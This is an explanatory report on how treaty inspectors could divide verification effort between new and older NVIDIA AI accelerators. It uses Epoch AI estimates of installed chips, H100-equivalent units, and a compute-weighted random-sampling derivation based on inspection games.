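# Which AI chips should treaty inspectors check first? Dividing verification effort between new and old accelerators

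## The question of which chips to check, and the terms it needs

AI accelerators are chips specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are sold by the American company NVIDIA, which releases a new generation every two or three years. Developers of large models use them by the tens of thousands. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, but none is in force. Governments that signed one would want to know whether the others were complying, and the usual proposal is to check by counting, tracking and inspecting accelerators.

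Inspectors can make a limited number of visits, and governments will tolerate a limited number of foreigners in their data centres, so somebody would have to decide how much attention each chip generation gets. At one common setting, an NVIDIA chip of the 2026 generation does the work of about thirteen from 2020, but the older chips are numerous, poorly recorded and still running. No government or research group appears to have published a verification budget broken down by chip generation, so any answer has to draw on related evidence.

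### Why the checks go through chips

Training a large model takes data, software and computation. Anyone can copy data and software without leaving much trace, but computation needs hardware, which has an owner and a location and uses electricity. The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they spend on it, so a country that can account for its chips and their hours can show that it has not carried out a forbidden run.

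An inspectorate could instead look for suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this would work less well. A run that needs 100,000 H100s (NVIDIA's 2022 chip) could be split among 20 sites of 5,000 each, provided that distributed training (running one job across distant data centres) works well enough. Even if the split added 30% to the cost, they think a state bent on cheating would pay it. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and some 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts when they wrote. Over 80% of data-centre electricity then went to work other than AI, so a search of buildings would mostly turn up the wrong ones. The supply of high-end chips is much narrower, with fewer than 20 factories that matter. The argument about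 splitting runs depends on distributed training working at full scale, which Scher and Thiergart expected but did not demonstrate.

### Declaration, tracking and inspection

Under declaration, the owner reports how many accelerators of each model it holds and where they are. The combined reports form a chip registry that lists every chip's serial number, owner and location. Declaration is cheap and works for hardware of any age, but the registry is accurate only if owners report honestly.

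In an inspection, people visit a site to test the declaration. They count the chips, compare serial numbers and perhaps examine what the chips are computing. They can only visit sites they have been told about.

Tracking follows a chip between those moments, from the factory through sale and resale to its retirement, meaning its removal from use by failure, scrapping or verified destruction. It can use shipping records, cameras in data centres or, on suitable chips, signals that reveal a rough location. If a factory shipped 50,000 chips to a country that has declared 40,000, the other 10,000 are unaccounted for. Tracking can therefore point to undeclared stock, meaning chips that exist but never entered the registry.

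A chip's age affects how much work verification takes. Scher and Thiergart describe a plan to establish where each chip is at one moment and track it from then on. For a new chip, that moment can be when it leaves the factory. For a chip that has already left, inspectors have to start from the owner's report and a visit, and the chip probably has no hardware for proving its location. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart urged governments in 2024 to start tracking the resale of H100s immediately, before any agreement existed. Coverage, the share of a group of chips that is declared, tracked or open to inspection, could easily be nearly complete for one generation and poor for the one before it.

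### NVIDIA's generations

The table gives rated speeds in trillions of operations per second. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using 8 bits instead of 16 stores each number less exactly but usually lets the chip work about twice as fast.

| Generation and chip | Launch | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 16 or 32 | 300 |
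| Ampere, A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 (integers) | 1,248 (integers) | 40 or 80 | 400 |
| Hopper, H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | up to 700 |
| Blackwell, B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | up to 192 | up to 1,200 |
| Blackwell Ultra, B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | up to 288 | up to 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | no figure per chip |

All speeds in the table are "dense" rates. NVIDIA often advertises "sparse" rates, which are up to twice as high but which a chip reaches only when many of the numbers it multiplies are zeros in a set pattern. NVIDIA (2021) says sparsity helps with running models more readily than with training them. The V100 row follows NVIDIA (2019). NVIDIA lists sparse rates for the H100, so the table halves them. For Blackwell, it gives totals for boards of eight chips, so the table divides them by eight. The memory and power ceilings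 for Blackwell come from a comparison in which NVIDIA rates the chips about a tenth faster than on those boards. Rubin is now in full production. Its headline speed of 50,000 at 4 bits is also a sparse rate, so the table uses the training rate instead. NVIDIA gives no wattage for a single Rubin chip but fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2,500 watts of site power per chip.

A dash means that the chip's tensor cores, the units that do the heavy matrix arithmetic, lack that format. The word "integers" means that the A100's 8-bit and 4-bit modes handle only whole numbers. Training produces values of very different sizes, so developers normally use floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to record scale. NVIDIA first offered these at 8 bits with Hopper and at 4 bits with Blackwell. An A100 or V100 can still train the same model, but it has to do so at 16 bits.

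### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips this unlike needs a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 at a stated precision:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100)

At 16 bits, an A100 counts for 312 ÷ 989, or about 0.32. A B200 counts for about 2.3 and a Rubin chip for about 4.0.

The definition needs "at a stated precision" because the choice of precision can change a chip's rating. *AI Chip Sales*, a running estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI hardware, bases the unit on dense 8-bit speed. In 2024 Epoch AI was still using 16-bit speed. The switch makes no difference for most of the table. An A100 stays at 0.32 if its integer mode counts, and a B200 stays at 2.3. But a Rubin chip goes from 4.0 to 8.8, so a country with a million of them would more than double its declared computing power just by switching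 to the 8-bit measure.

A treaty that carelessly defined its unit by 8-bit integer operations would rate NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, below the A100, which launched six years earlier. NVIDIA has almost dropped 8-bit integer arithmetic from its recent chips, and Rubin performs only 250 trillion of these operations per second, compared with the A100's 624 trillion.

The H100 has no native 4-bit speed to use as a baseline, but chips can instead be compared in the fastest floating-point format each supports. By this measure, a B200 at 4 bits is equivalent to 4.5 H100s at 8 bits, a Rubin chip to nearly 18, and an A100, whose fastest format is 16-bit, to only 0.16. NVIDIA (2022) made the same kind of comparison when it launched the H100, claiming a factor of 6.4 by comparing the new chip's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed.

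AI chips can train models at 4 bits, but inspectors may overestimate the gain in speed if they rely on the chips' ratings. *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips finished a standard training benchmark, based on a language model with 405 billion parameters, in 64.6 minutes at 4 bits. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 ordinary Blackwell chips at 8 bits, whereas the rated speeds implied a factor of three.

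Speed is also only one property of a chip. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. An agreement that covered the use of models as well as their training would understate the capacity of new chips if it relied on H100-equivalents alone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies disclose what they use their computing power for, and that each publish its conversion ratios beside its totals. A treaty could adopt the same rule so that other parties could recalculate the totals when the ratios go out of date.

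### How long 10,000 chips would need

Take a training run of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Give the developer 10,000 chips of one generation and assume 40% utilization, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed once delays and the traffic between them have taken their toll. The time in seconds is then

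10^25 ÷ (10,000 × rated speed × 0.4)

For the A100 the bottom line comes to 1.25 × 10^18 operations per second, and the run takes about 8 million seconds, or 93 days. The same calculation from NVIDIA's ratings gives the rest:

| Chip | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | Days at 16 bits | Fastest floating-point format | Days in that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.13 | 231 | 16-bit | 231 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 93 | 16-bit | 93 |
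| H100 | 1 | 29 | 8-bit | 15 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 13 | 4-bit | 3.2 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 13 | 4-bit | 2.1 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 7 | 4-bit | 0.8 |

The last column is too favorable to the new chips, because it assumes 40% at every precision and the benchmark above suggests that they lose some of their advantage at 4 bits. The V100 row is probably too favorable as well. V100s have little memory and slow links, so a developer would have to split a large model into more pieces and spend more time passing data among them.

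Even so, every row ends in a finished model. Ten thousand A100s need about three months.

### Concentrate the effort, or spread it

One view is that inspectors should put most of their effort into the newest chips. A hall with 5,000 Rubin chips holds about 20,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, while a hall with 5,000 A100s holds about 1,600. If both halls take about the same effort to visit, inspectors cover far more computing power by visiting the Rubin hall. New chips are also the easiest to follow, since tracking can begin at the factory, and they make up most of the capacity being added. By early 2026, the B300 alone accounted for most of the computing capacity NVIDIA was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Old chips, meanwhile, fail and are scrapped. Scher and Thiergart also point out that wider monitoring can intrude on privacy and reach into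 military sites, and their own scheme would exclude facilities that could not support a large training run. A moderate form of this view is compute-weighted sampling, which divides inspections among chip generations in proportion to the total computing power each holds.

The opposing view is that a government planning a secret run will use whatever hardware it is least likely to be caught with, so if inspectors neglect A100s, it will use A100s. On this view, the value of a single chip hardly matters compared with whether all the unwatched chips together reach the violation threshold, the amount of computing power needed for a significant breach of the agreement. To finish the 10^25 FLOP run in 30 days at 16 bits and the same utilization, the violator would need about 9,700 H100s or about 31,000 A100s. The A100s would fill six or seven sites of 5,000 chips, a size that Scher and Thiergart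 think a state could probably hide. Counting the chips alone, they would draw about 12 megawatts against 7 for the H100s, and a state could afford the extra electricity. The same run would take 77,000 V100s, so the argument for spreading effort gets weaker as the hardware gets older.

Algorithmic progress, by contrast, lets older chips do more over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a model requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would require about 1,000 in 2024. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so after one year of progress at that rate, an A100 can do what an H100 did the year before.

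Whether this should worry inspectors depends on what the agreement is for. If it is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, old chips become more dangerous each year they survive. If it is meant to restrain whoever has the most capable models, better algorithms help the owners of new chips just as much. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring the actors with the most computing power may then be enough. They expect that monitoring will have to widen over time, although in the most favourable case covering the 50 largest data centres might be enough. They considered the size of sites and did not divide the effort by the age of the chips.

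The case for spreading verification effort across new and old chips also depends on there being enough old chips. A violator can turn to neglected A100s only if tens of thousands are within reach, still working and not already accounted for.

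## How much computing power each NVIDIA generation holds, 2017 to 2026

Old chips are plentiful. At the end of 2024 the world had roughly 2.6 million working Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100, and the 30-day secret run considered above would take about 31,000 of them. The 2.6 million figure is calculated from an Epoch AI estimate, because NVIDIA does not regularly publish sales by model. Epoch AI has published two series that are easy to confuse.

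Epoch AI's stock series covers NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2017 to the end of 2024. It measures them at dense 16-bit speed and subtracts chips that have probably failed, so it approximates the installed base, meaning the accelerators sold and still working. The sales series starts in 2022, includes other makers' chips, uses dense 8-bit speed and does not subtract retired chips. The difference in precision barely matters until Rubin chips enter the totals in large numbers, so the two series can be shown side by side.

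### How Epoch AI built the stock series

NVIDIA reports its quarterly data-centre revenue but does not break it down by chip model. Epoch AI estimated the split using its dataset of large AI computing clusters. (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes such a dataset, with over 500 systems.) It counted the chips of each model that entered service in those clusters and multiplied each count by an estimated price, which it assumed to fall 30% a year. It also assumed that chips start work three months after their sale and that a fifth of the revenue came from networking equipment. The clusters accounted for only about a fifth of total spending, so Epoch AI scaled the counts up to match. Finally, it multiplied the counts by each chip's speed and removed chips as they aged, assuming an average lifespan of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

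The estimated total at the end of 2024 was 3.9 × 10^21 operations per second, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10^21. The estimate ranged from 3 to 5 × 10^21 under other assumptions about prices and delays.

The split between generations is less certain than the total because it assumes that the four-fifths of spending outside the dataset went to the same mix of chips as the fifth inside it. The dataset focuses on sites with at least 1,500 H100-equivalents, so if smaller buyers preferred cheaper, older models, the series understates the chips that inspectors would have the most trouble finding.

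### Ampere's share collapsed and its total did not

The table gives the totals in exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 operations per second. One exaFLOP/s is about a thousand H100s.

| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2020 | 100 (95%) | 3.4 (3%) | – |
| Q4 2021 | 110 (33%) | 220 (66%) | – |
| Q4 2022 | 110 (12%) | 740 (87%) | – |
| Q1 2023 | 100 (11%) | 840 (86%) | 28 (3%) |
| Q4 2023 | 81 (6%) | 880 (62%) | 460 (33%) |
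| Q4 2024 | 81 (2%) | 820 (21%) | 3,000 (77%) |

Ampere's share of NVIDIA's installed computing power rose from 3% to 87% in a little over two years, then fell to 21% in two more. Epoch AI finds that a generation's share usually drops below half about four years after its introduction, and Ampere's did in early 2024.

Ampere's share of the stock fell because customers added about 3,000 exaFLOP/s of Hopper. Very few Ampere chips had left the stock. Their total computing power fell from 880 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2023 to 820 a year later, which was still more than when Ampere made up 87% of the stock.

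If an inspectorate had divided 1,000 visits a year by compute-weighted sampling, Ampere sites would have received about 870 of them at the end of 2022 and 210 at the end of 2024. Their inspections would have fallen by three-quarters even though they held slightly more computing power than before. That might be reasonable if the aim is to know where most of the world's computing power is. But the violation threshold is an absolute amount, so H100 purchases elsewhere don't change how close a hidden hall of A100s is to it.

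### Counting chips instead of computing power

Dividing each generation's total computing power by the 16-bit speed of its main chip gives a rough number of chips. Epoch AI has not published these counts for the end of 2024, which are calculated from its totals.

| Generation | Total (exaFLOP/s) | Speed per chip (trillions per second) | Chips | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
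| Volta | 81 | 125 | 0.65 million | 10% | 2% |
| Ampere | 820 | 312 | 2.6 million | 42% | 21% |
| Hopper | 3,000 | 989 | 3.0 million | 48% | 77% |

Much of an inspector's work depends on the number of chips, since checking the serial number of an A100 takes as long as checking that of an H100. A full count of Ampere chips would therefore have taken about 42% of the labour and covered 21% of the computing power. The ratio is worse for Volta, at 10% of the labour for 2% of the computing power.

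The counts are calculated as if every Ampere chip were an A100 and every Hopper chip an H100, so the true numbers would be higher if some are slower variants. The Volta count is probably too high. In Epoch AI's data, Volta stays at exactly 81 exaFLOP/s for the last six quarters. Pascal, the generation before it, does not shrink between late 2018 and the end of 2024, although an average lifespan of five years should have removed most Pascal chips by then. Applying that lifespan consistently to Volta would leave closer to 400,000 chips than 650,000.

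### Blackwell in the sales series

The stock series ends just before Blackwell appears in it. In its sales series, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 1.0 million Ampere chips, 5.9 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell between February 2022 and late October 2025. Epoch AI has also published spending by chip for the whole fourth quarter of 2025, which at its usual prices would have bought about 1.2 million Blackwell chips. Allowing for the overlap in October, that brings the Blackwell total to roughly 3.4 million by the end of the year.

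The sales series leaves out A100s sold before February 2022. The stock series lists Ampere at 310 exaFLOP/s in early 2022, equal to about a million A100s. Adding these brings the number ever sold to about 2.0 million. The next table, also a calculation, combines these figures without subtracting retired chips. It counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, as Epoch AI does, because NVIDIA rates the chips slightly higher in its rack-sized systems.

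| Generation, sold by end of 2025 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 2.0 million | 0.6 million | 18% | 5% |
| Hopper | 5.9 million | 4.7 million | 52% | 33% |
| Blackwell | 3.4 million | 8.7 million | 30% | 62% |

Hopper was the leading generation for less time than Ampere. On these figures, it dropped below half of NVIDIA's computing power in the third quarter of 2025, about three years after its first sales. NVIDIA's sales of H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later. So 70% of the NVIDIA chips in the table belong to generations whose production had almost ended by the end of 2025. A registry that began with new production would miss nearly all of these chips, which hold 38% of the computing power.

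The two series differ on Ampere. The stock series implies that owners put about 1.7 million A100s into service during 2022, while the sales series puts NVIDIA's Ampere sales at about 730,000 chips from February to December. Prices probably explain most of the gap. NVIDIA earned $11.3 billion from computing hardware and related services in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. Spread over 1.7 million chips, that is under $7,000 each, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives A100 prices of $10,000 to $15,000. The lower count looks more believable. It would make Ampere about a third of NVIDIA's chips at the end of 2024, rather than 42%, and about a sixth of the computing power.

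The one outside check on the newer generations is a statement by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The match on Hopper is not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that fixing a mistake in the price data pushed the H100 and H200 count above NVIDIA's own figure, after which Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and the count returned close to its earlier level.

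Huang's slide listed 6 million Blackwells, but NVIDIA was counting pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell contains two. Two governments could honestly declare the number of chips in the same warehouse and differ by a factor of two, so a registry has to define what counts as one chip.

Chips within a generation also differ in computing power. Nearly 1.5 million of the Hopper chips are H20s, a model that NVIDIA slowed down for the Chinese market. An H20 is rated at 0.15 of an H100 and less than half of an A100, although it came out almost four years after the A100. H20s make up a quarter of all Hopper chips but only 5% of Hopper's computing power. An inspectorate that ranked chips by launch date would put H20s well ahead of A100s, which is probably the wrong order for training.

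### 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the makers it tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million in all. If sales keep growing at that pace, 2026 will add about 25 million, for a total of around 45 million. By this extrapolation, all the Ampere chips ever sold would make up at most 2% of the total, and the inspectorate with 1,000 visits would make no more than 20 of them to Ampere sites.

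Rubin has contributed little to the growth so far. NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by its quarter ending in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* reported that large shipments would begin only in the fourth quarter.

### Chips from other makers

NVIDIA accounts for a little over 60% of the computing power in the sales series, and Google is second. According to Epoch AI, Google had bought about 5.7 million of its own TPUs by early November 2025, with the computing power of 3.1 million H100s. About 2.4 million of those TPUs are the v5e, a 2023 model rated at a fifth of an H100. TPUs ought to be easy to declare because Google apparently owned all of them until recently, but Google and its supplier Broadcom have now begun selling them to other companies. Newer models are arriving quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom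 shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is at least twice the computing power of all the Ampere chips ever sold.

Outside estimates of chip numbers can be far off, and an overestimate could send inspectors looking for chips that don't exist. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main AI accelerator. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, 1.1 million fewer than the estimate.

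Estimates vary more for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker. Epoch AI estimates that it produced about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure is 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely within China. Adding Huawei's 2024 output to the larger estimate gives about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. AMD adds about 1.0 million. Epoch AI thinks the makers it leaves out, including Intel, Microsoft and Meta, account for less than a tenth of the world total.

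Inspectors could also use these numbers to decide where to go. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### How long old chips stay in use

Epoch AI ignores retirement in its sales series because sales are growing much faster than chips wear out. This is reasonable for the world total, but NVIDIA had almost stopped selling Ampere chips by the end of 2023, so Ampere's total computing power can now change almost only through retirement.

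The stock series uses an average chip lifespan of five years, a compromise between estimates from two failure records. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 NVIDIA Titan processors in one supercomputer for six years, and Epoch AI takes an average of 2.9 years between failures per chip from that record. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 failures among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3.1 model, or about one failure per chip every nine years. Many of these faults did not destroy the chip, so Epoch AI treats both figures as minimum lifespans.

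Owners also replace chips that still work, because a newer model earns more from the same space and electricity. When a site upgrades, Epoch AI removes the old chips from its cluster data, but the owner may have sold them. Epoch acknowledges that chips going offline are harder to track than chips coming online, and that it probably counts some second-hand chips twice. A100s and H100s seem to have sold for about half their original price two years after release, so owners have a good reason not to scrap them. A treaty therefore could not count a chip as retired just because it had left a known data centre.

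Owners had little reason to switch off old chips in 2026. According to Wccftech, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that rental prices had risen 20% for the H100 and nearly 15% for the A100 since the start of the year. NVIDIA benefits from this claim, since customers pay more for chips that hold their value. If she is right, the A100 was gaining value six years after its launch.

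Research papers also suggest that Volta is going out of use and Ampere is not. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 mentions of the A100, practically unchanged from the year before, against 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. Mentions of the V100 dropped 34%. Papers lag behind purchases, and universities keep hardware longer than AI companies do, so these counts are weak evidence about the largest data centres.

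The number of Ampere chips left at the end of 2026 depends mostly on their average lifespan. The table shows results calculated from the purchase record for three average lifespans, each with the same 1.5-year spread that Epoch AI uses. The first row uses the lower count of chips ever sold, and the second uses the count that the stock series implies.

| Ampere chips ever sold | Average life of 3 years | 5 years | 9 years |
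|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 0.3 million | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |
| 2.9 million | 0.5 million | 1.7 million | 2.8 million |

The three-year column is hard to reconcile with firm rental prices and steady use in research, and the failure records also suggest longer lives. Even in that column, 300,000 chips remain, about ten times as many as the 30-day run requires. At five years, a violator would have to gather 2% or 3% of the surviving chips.

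## Shavit's 2023 proposal to inspect random samples of chips

Suppose an owner has diverted 3% of the surviving Ampere chips to a forbidden training run. Inspectors don't have to examine all 1.2 million of them to find out. If they pick chips at random, about one check in 33 will land on a diverted chip, and after 100 checks they have a 95% chance of having found at least one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit built a verification scheme around this kind of sampling. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

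### What the chips record

Inspecting one chip can reveal a large training run, because developers split such a run across thousands of chips that all work on the same model. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The snapshot stays on the chip for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove how it produced those weights. An inspector who reads a chip's log can then check which declared run produced each snapshot, and the owner has to explain any snapshot that no permitted run accounts for.

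Inspectors test the developer's account by re-running parts of the declared training and checking whether they get the same result. Scher and Thiergart adopt this part of the scheme but say it would be difficult, because it needs a data centre that every party trusts not to leak the model or the data.

The log also makes the timing of an inspection less important. As long as the owner cannot erase the log, an inspector can find evidence of a forbidden run after it ends, rather than having to reach the chip during the run.

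The scheme also needs a chip registry that lists owners. Shavit proposes monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. Consumer devices would be exempt. He also considers the case where several owners pool their chips for one training run. A sample that is large enough for each owner separately may then be too small for all of them together.

He also acknowledges that inspectors may be unable to locate some older chips. This is a worse problem than a missing log, because a random sample cannot include an unregistered A100, whereas an inspector can still visit an A100 that keeps no log, see where it is and perhaps see what it is computing.

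### How later proposals use sampling

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) keeps Shavit's idea of re-running segments of training, and would also use random samples to check where chips are and who owns them, from manufacture to destruction. For chips whose own security features are too weak, it describes external devices, such as network cable taps and power sensors, that engineers could add to existing hardware. Many of these devices have yet to be built or stress-tested.

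*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, one of which is to watch customs data for unexplained imports of AI hardware. It lists the use of older chips as a way around this method. A violator who already has the chips does not have to import any.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed practical plan for random inspections, although the plan is meant to enforce US export controls. Officials would draw serial numbers at random from a central registry and ask the owners to send in those chips. An owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip by an established carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline is short so that a smuggler would not have time to bring the chip back from another country. Officials would check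 the chip's identity and return it.

Returning the requested chips would be a small burden for owners. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at one American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. At that rate, owners of the 6.3 million NVIDIA chips in use at the end of 2024 would have swapped about 28,000 a year anyway. However, a return request establishes only that the chip is where it should be. Inspectors would learn nothing about past training runs unless the chip also kept a log of the kind Shavit proposed.

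None of these proposals appears to divide the sample among chip generations.

### Extending the sample to several generations

The following derivation extends Shavit's idea and is not a published result. Let C be the total computing power of a chip generation, in H100-equivalents, and n the number of random checks that inspectors make on that generation in a given period. Let T be the violation threshold, also in H100-equivalents.

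A violator who takes all of T from one generation uses a fraction T ÷ C of its chips. Each check misses with probability 1 − T ÷ C, so all n checks miss with probability (1 − T ÷ C) multiplied by itself n times. When the fraction is small, this is close to exp(−n × T ÷ C), where exp(−x) means e to the power −x. The detection probability is therefore

detection probability ≈ 1 − exp(−n × T ÷ C)

The approximation slightly understates the true probability, so it errs on the safe side.

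T is the same for every generation. To give each one the same protection, inspectors have to keep n ÷ C the same, which means making checks in proportion to computing power. This is compute-weighted sampling. For a detection probability of 95%, the exponent has to be about −3, since exp(−3) is 0.05, and so

n = 3 × C ÷ T

An A100 gets fewer checks than an H100 under this rule because a violator needs more A100s to get the same computing power. A violator who wants 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 100,000 H100s or about 317,000 A100s, and if every chip were equally likely to be checked, inspectors would be more likely to find one of the A100s. Inspectors could run a single lottery over the registry, without sorting chips by generation, in which each chip's chance of selection is proportional to its computing power. An A100 would then have 0.32 times the chance of an H100, and a V100 0.13 times.

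A violator might hope to do better by taking a little from each generation. Call the amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, adding up to T. The violator escapes only if the checks miss in every generation, so the separate probabilities of escape multiply and their exponents add:

probability of escape ≈ exp(−(n₁ × x₁ ÷ C₁ + n₂ × x₂ ÷ C₂ + …))

If n ÷ C has the same value k for every generation, the sum in the brackets is k × T however the violator divides the total, so the violator gains nothing by mixing generations. If n ÷ C is lower for one generation, the violator takes as much as possible from that generation first.

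### The end-2024 stock as an example

In this example, T is 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. At 40% utilization, that much hardware could complete a training run of about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, ten times the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At the end of 2024, Volta chips totaled about 82,000 H100-equivalents, Ampere chips 830,000 and Hopper chips 3.03 million. The rule requires 118 checks in total, and the table compares three ways of dividing them.

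| Division of 118 checks | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Detection if the violator uses Ampere | Detection if the violator uses Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By computing power | 2 | 25 | 91 | 95% | 95% |
| By number of chips | 12 | 49 | 57 | 99.7% | 85% |
| Hopper only | 0 | 0 | 118 | 0% | 98% |

The second row shows the result if every chip in the registry is equally likely to be drawn. A violator using H100s would escape detection 15% of the time instead of 5%. To raise the detection rate for Hopper chips to 95% while still drawing all chips with equal probability, inspectors would need about 189 checks, 60% more.

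Concentrating on Hopper is a much worse mistake, because it raises protection there by three percentage points and leaves Ampere, which has enough computing power for eight violations, with no protection.

Volta holds less than T, so nobody could commit the violation with V100s alone. If inspectors skipped V100s for that reason, a violator could use all of them without risk and would need only 18,000 H100-equivalents from other generations. On paper, the detection probability would drop to about 42%, but two checks prevent that. The real danger is smaller, because the violator would have to gather all the world's V100s and get them to work together, and Epoch AI's data probably overstate how many are left.

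A sample of only 118 chips is enough for a population of 6.3 million because a violation of 100,000 H100-equivalents is large, about one-fortieth of total computing power. The required number of checks is inversely proportional to T. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days needs about 9,700 H100-equivalents, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 1,200 checks.

If the chips keep no logs, inspectors have to make those checks during the run. For the larger run, that means 118 checks every 30 days, or roughly 1,400 a year. The violator could stretch the run over a year and use a twelfth as many chips, but would then face twelve times as many checks, so the chance of escaping detection would stay the same. However, inspectors might detect the violation much later.

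With a fixed budget of 1,000 visits, compute-weighting moved most of the effort away from Ampere as the Hopper stock grew. For a fixed T, the number of Ampere checks needed depends only on the Ampere stock. It was 22 at the end of 2022 and 25 two years later, while the total number of checks needed rose from 26 to 118 because owners had added so many Hopper chips. Compute-weighting therefore lowers protection for old chips only if the budget does not grow with the total stock.

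### Checks that cost more or reveal less

Checking an old chip may cost more than checking a new one. Old chips could be spread over more sites, and inspectors may have to travel to them when they could query newer chips remotely. This changes the budget but not the proportions of the checks. If inspectors have money left over, they should spend it wherever n ÷ C is lowest, because a violator would go there, until the ratios are equal again.

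Suppose each Ampere or Volta check costs three times as much as a Hopper check. The 118 checks then cost as much as about 172 Hopper checks, and the two older generations take nearly half of the money but account for only 23% of the checks. If the budget still covers only 118 Hopper checks, inspectors have to make fewer checks on every generation, and the detection probability falls to 87% for each. Cutting only the expensive Ampere checks would save money but give the violator a reason to use Ampere chips.

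The proportions do change if a check on an old chip is less likely to reveal misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, allows for this in its own calculations. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, separate the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of recognizing that it is false. If q is the probability that an inspector who checks a misused chip recognizes the misuse, the number of checks becomes

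n = 3 × C ÷ (q × T)

Inspectors might detect misuse of an H100 with a trustworthy log every time, but might detect misuse of an A100 without one only if they arrive at the right moment and understand what the chip is computing. If they catch a misused A100 one time in four, Ampere needs about 100 checks instead of 25, which is more than Hopper needs. The one in four is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured q for any generation of AI chips. But the division of effort is more sensitive to q than to the cost of a visit, and a treaty organisation could measure q by having a host misuse some chips on purpose and counting how many its inspectors catch.

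### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied problems like this since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspectorate with limited resources checks whether another party is obeying a rule, which that party may want to break and will break strategically. It distinguishes this from quality control in a factory, where defects occur by chance. A government hiding a training run will look at the inspection plan before choosing which chips to use, so inspectors can't just check the generation where they have found misuse most often, as they could if misuse were accidental.

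The usual solution is to make the other party indifferent between its options. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If the fare is f and the fine is b, the operator should check a fraction f ÷ b of passengers. A passenger without a ticket then pays as much in fines, on average, as an honest passenger pays in fares. Similarly, if n ÷ C is equal across chip generations, a violator who has studied the plan has no reason to prefer A100s to H100s.

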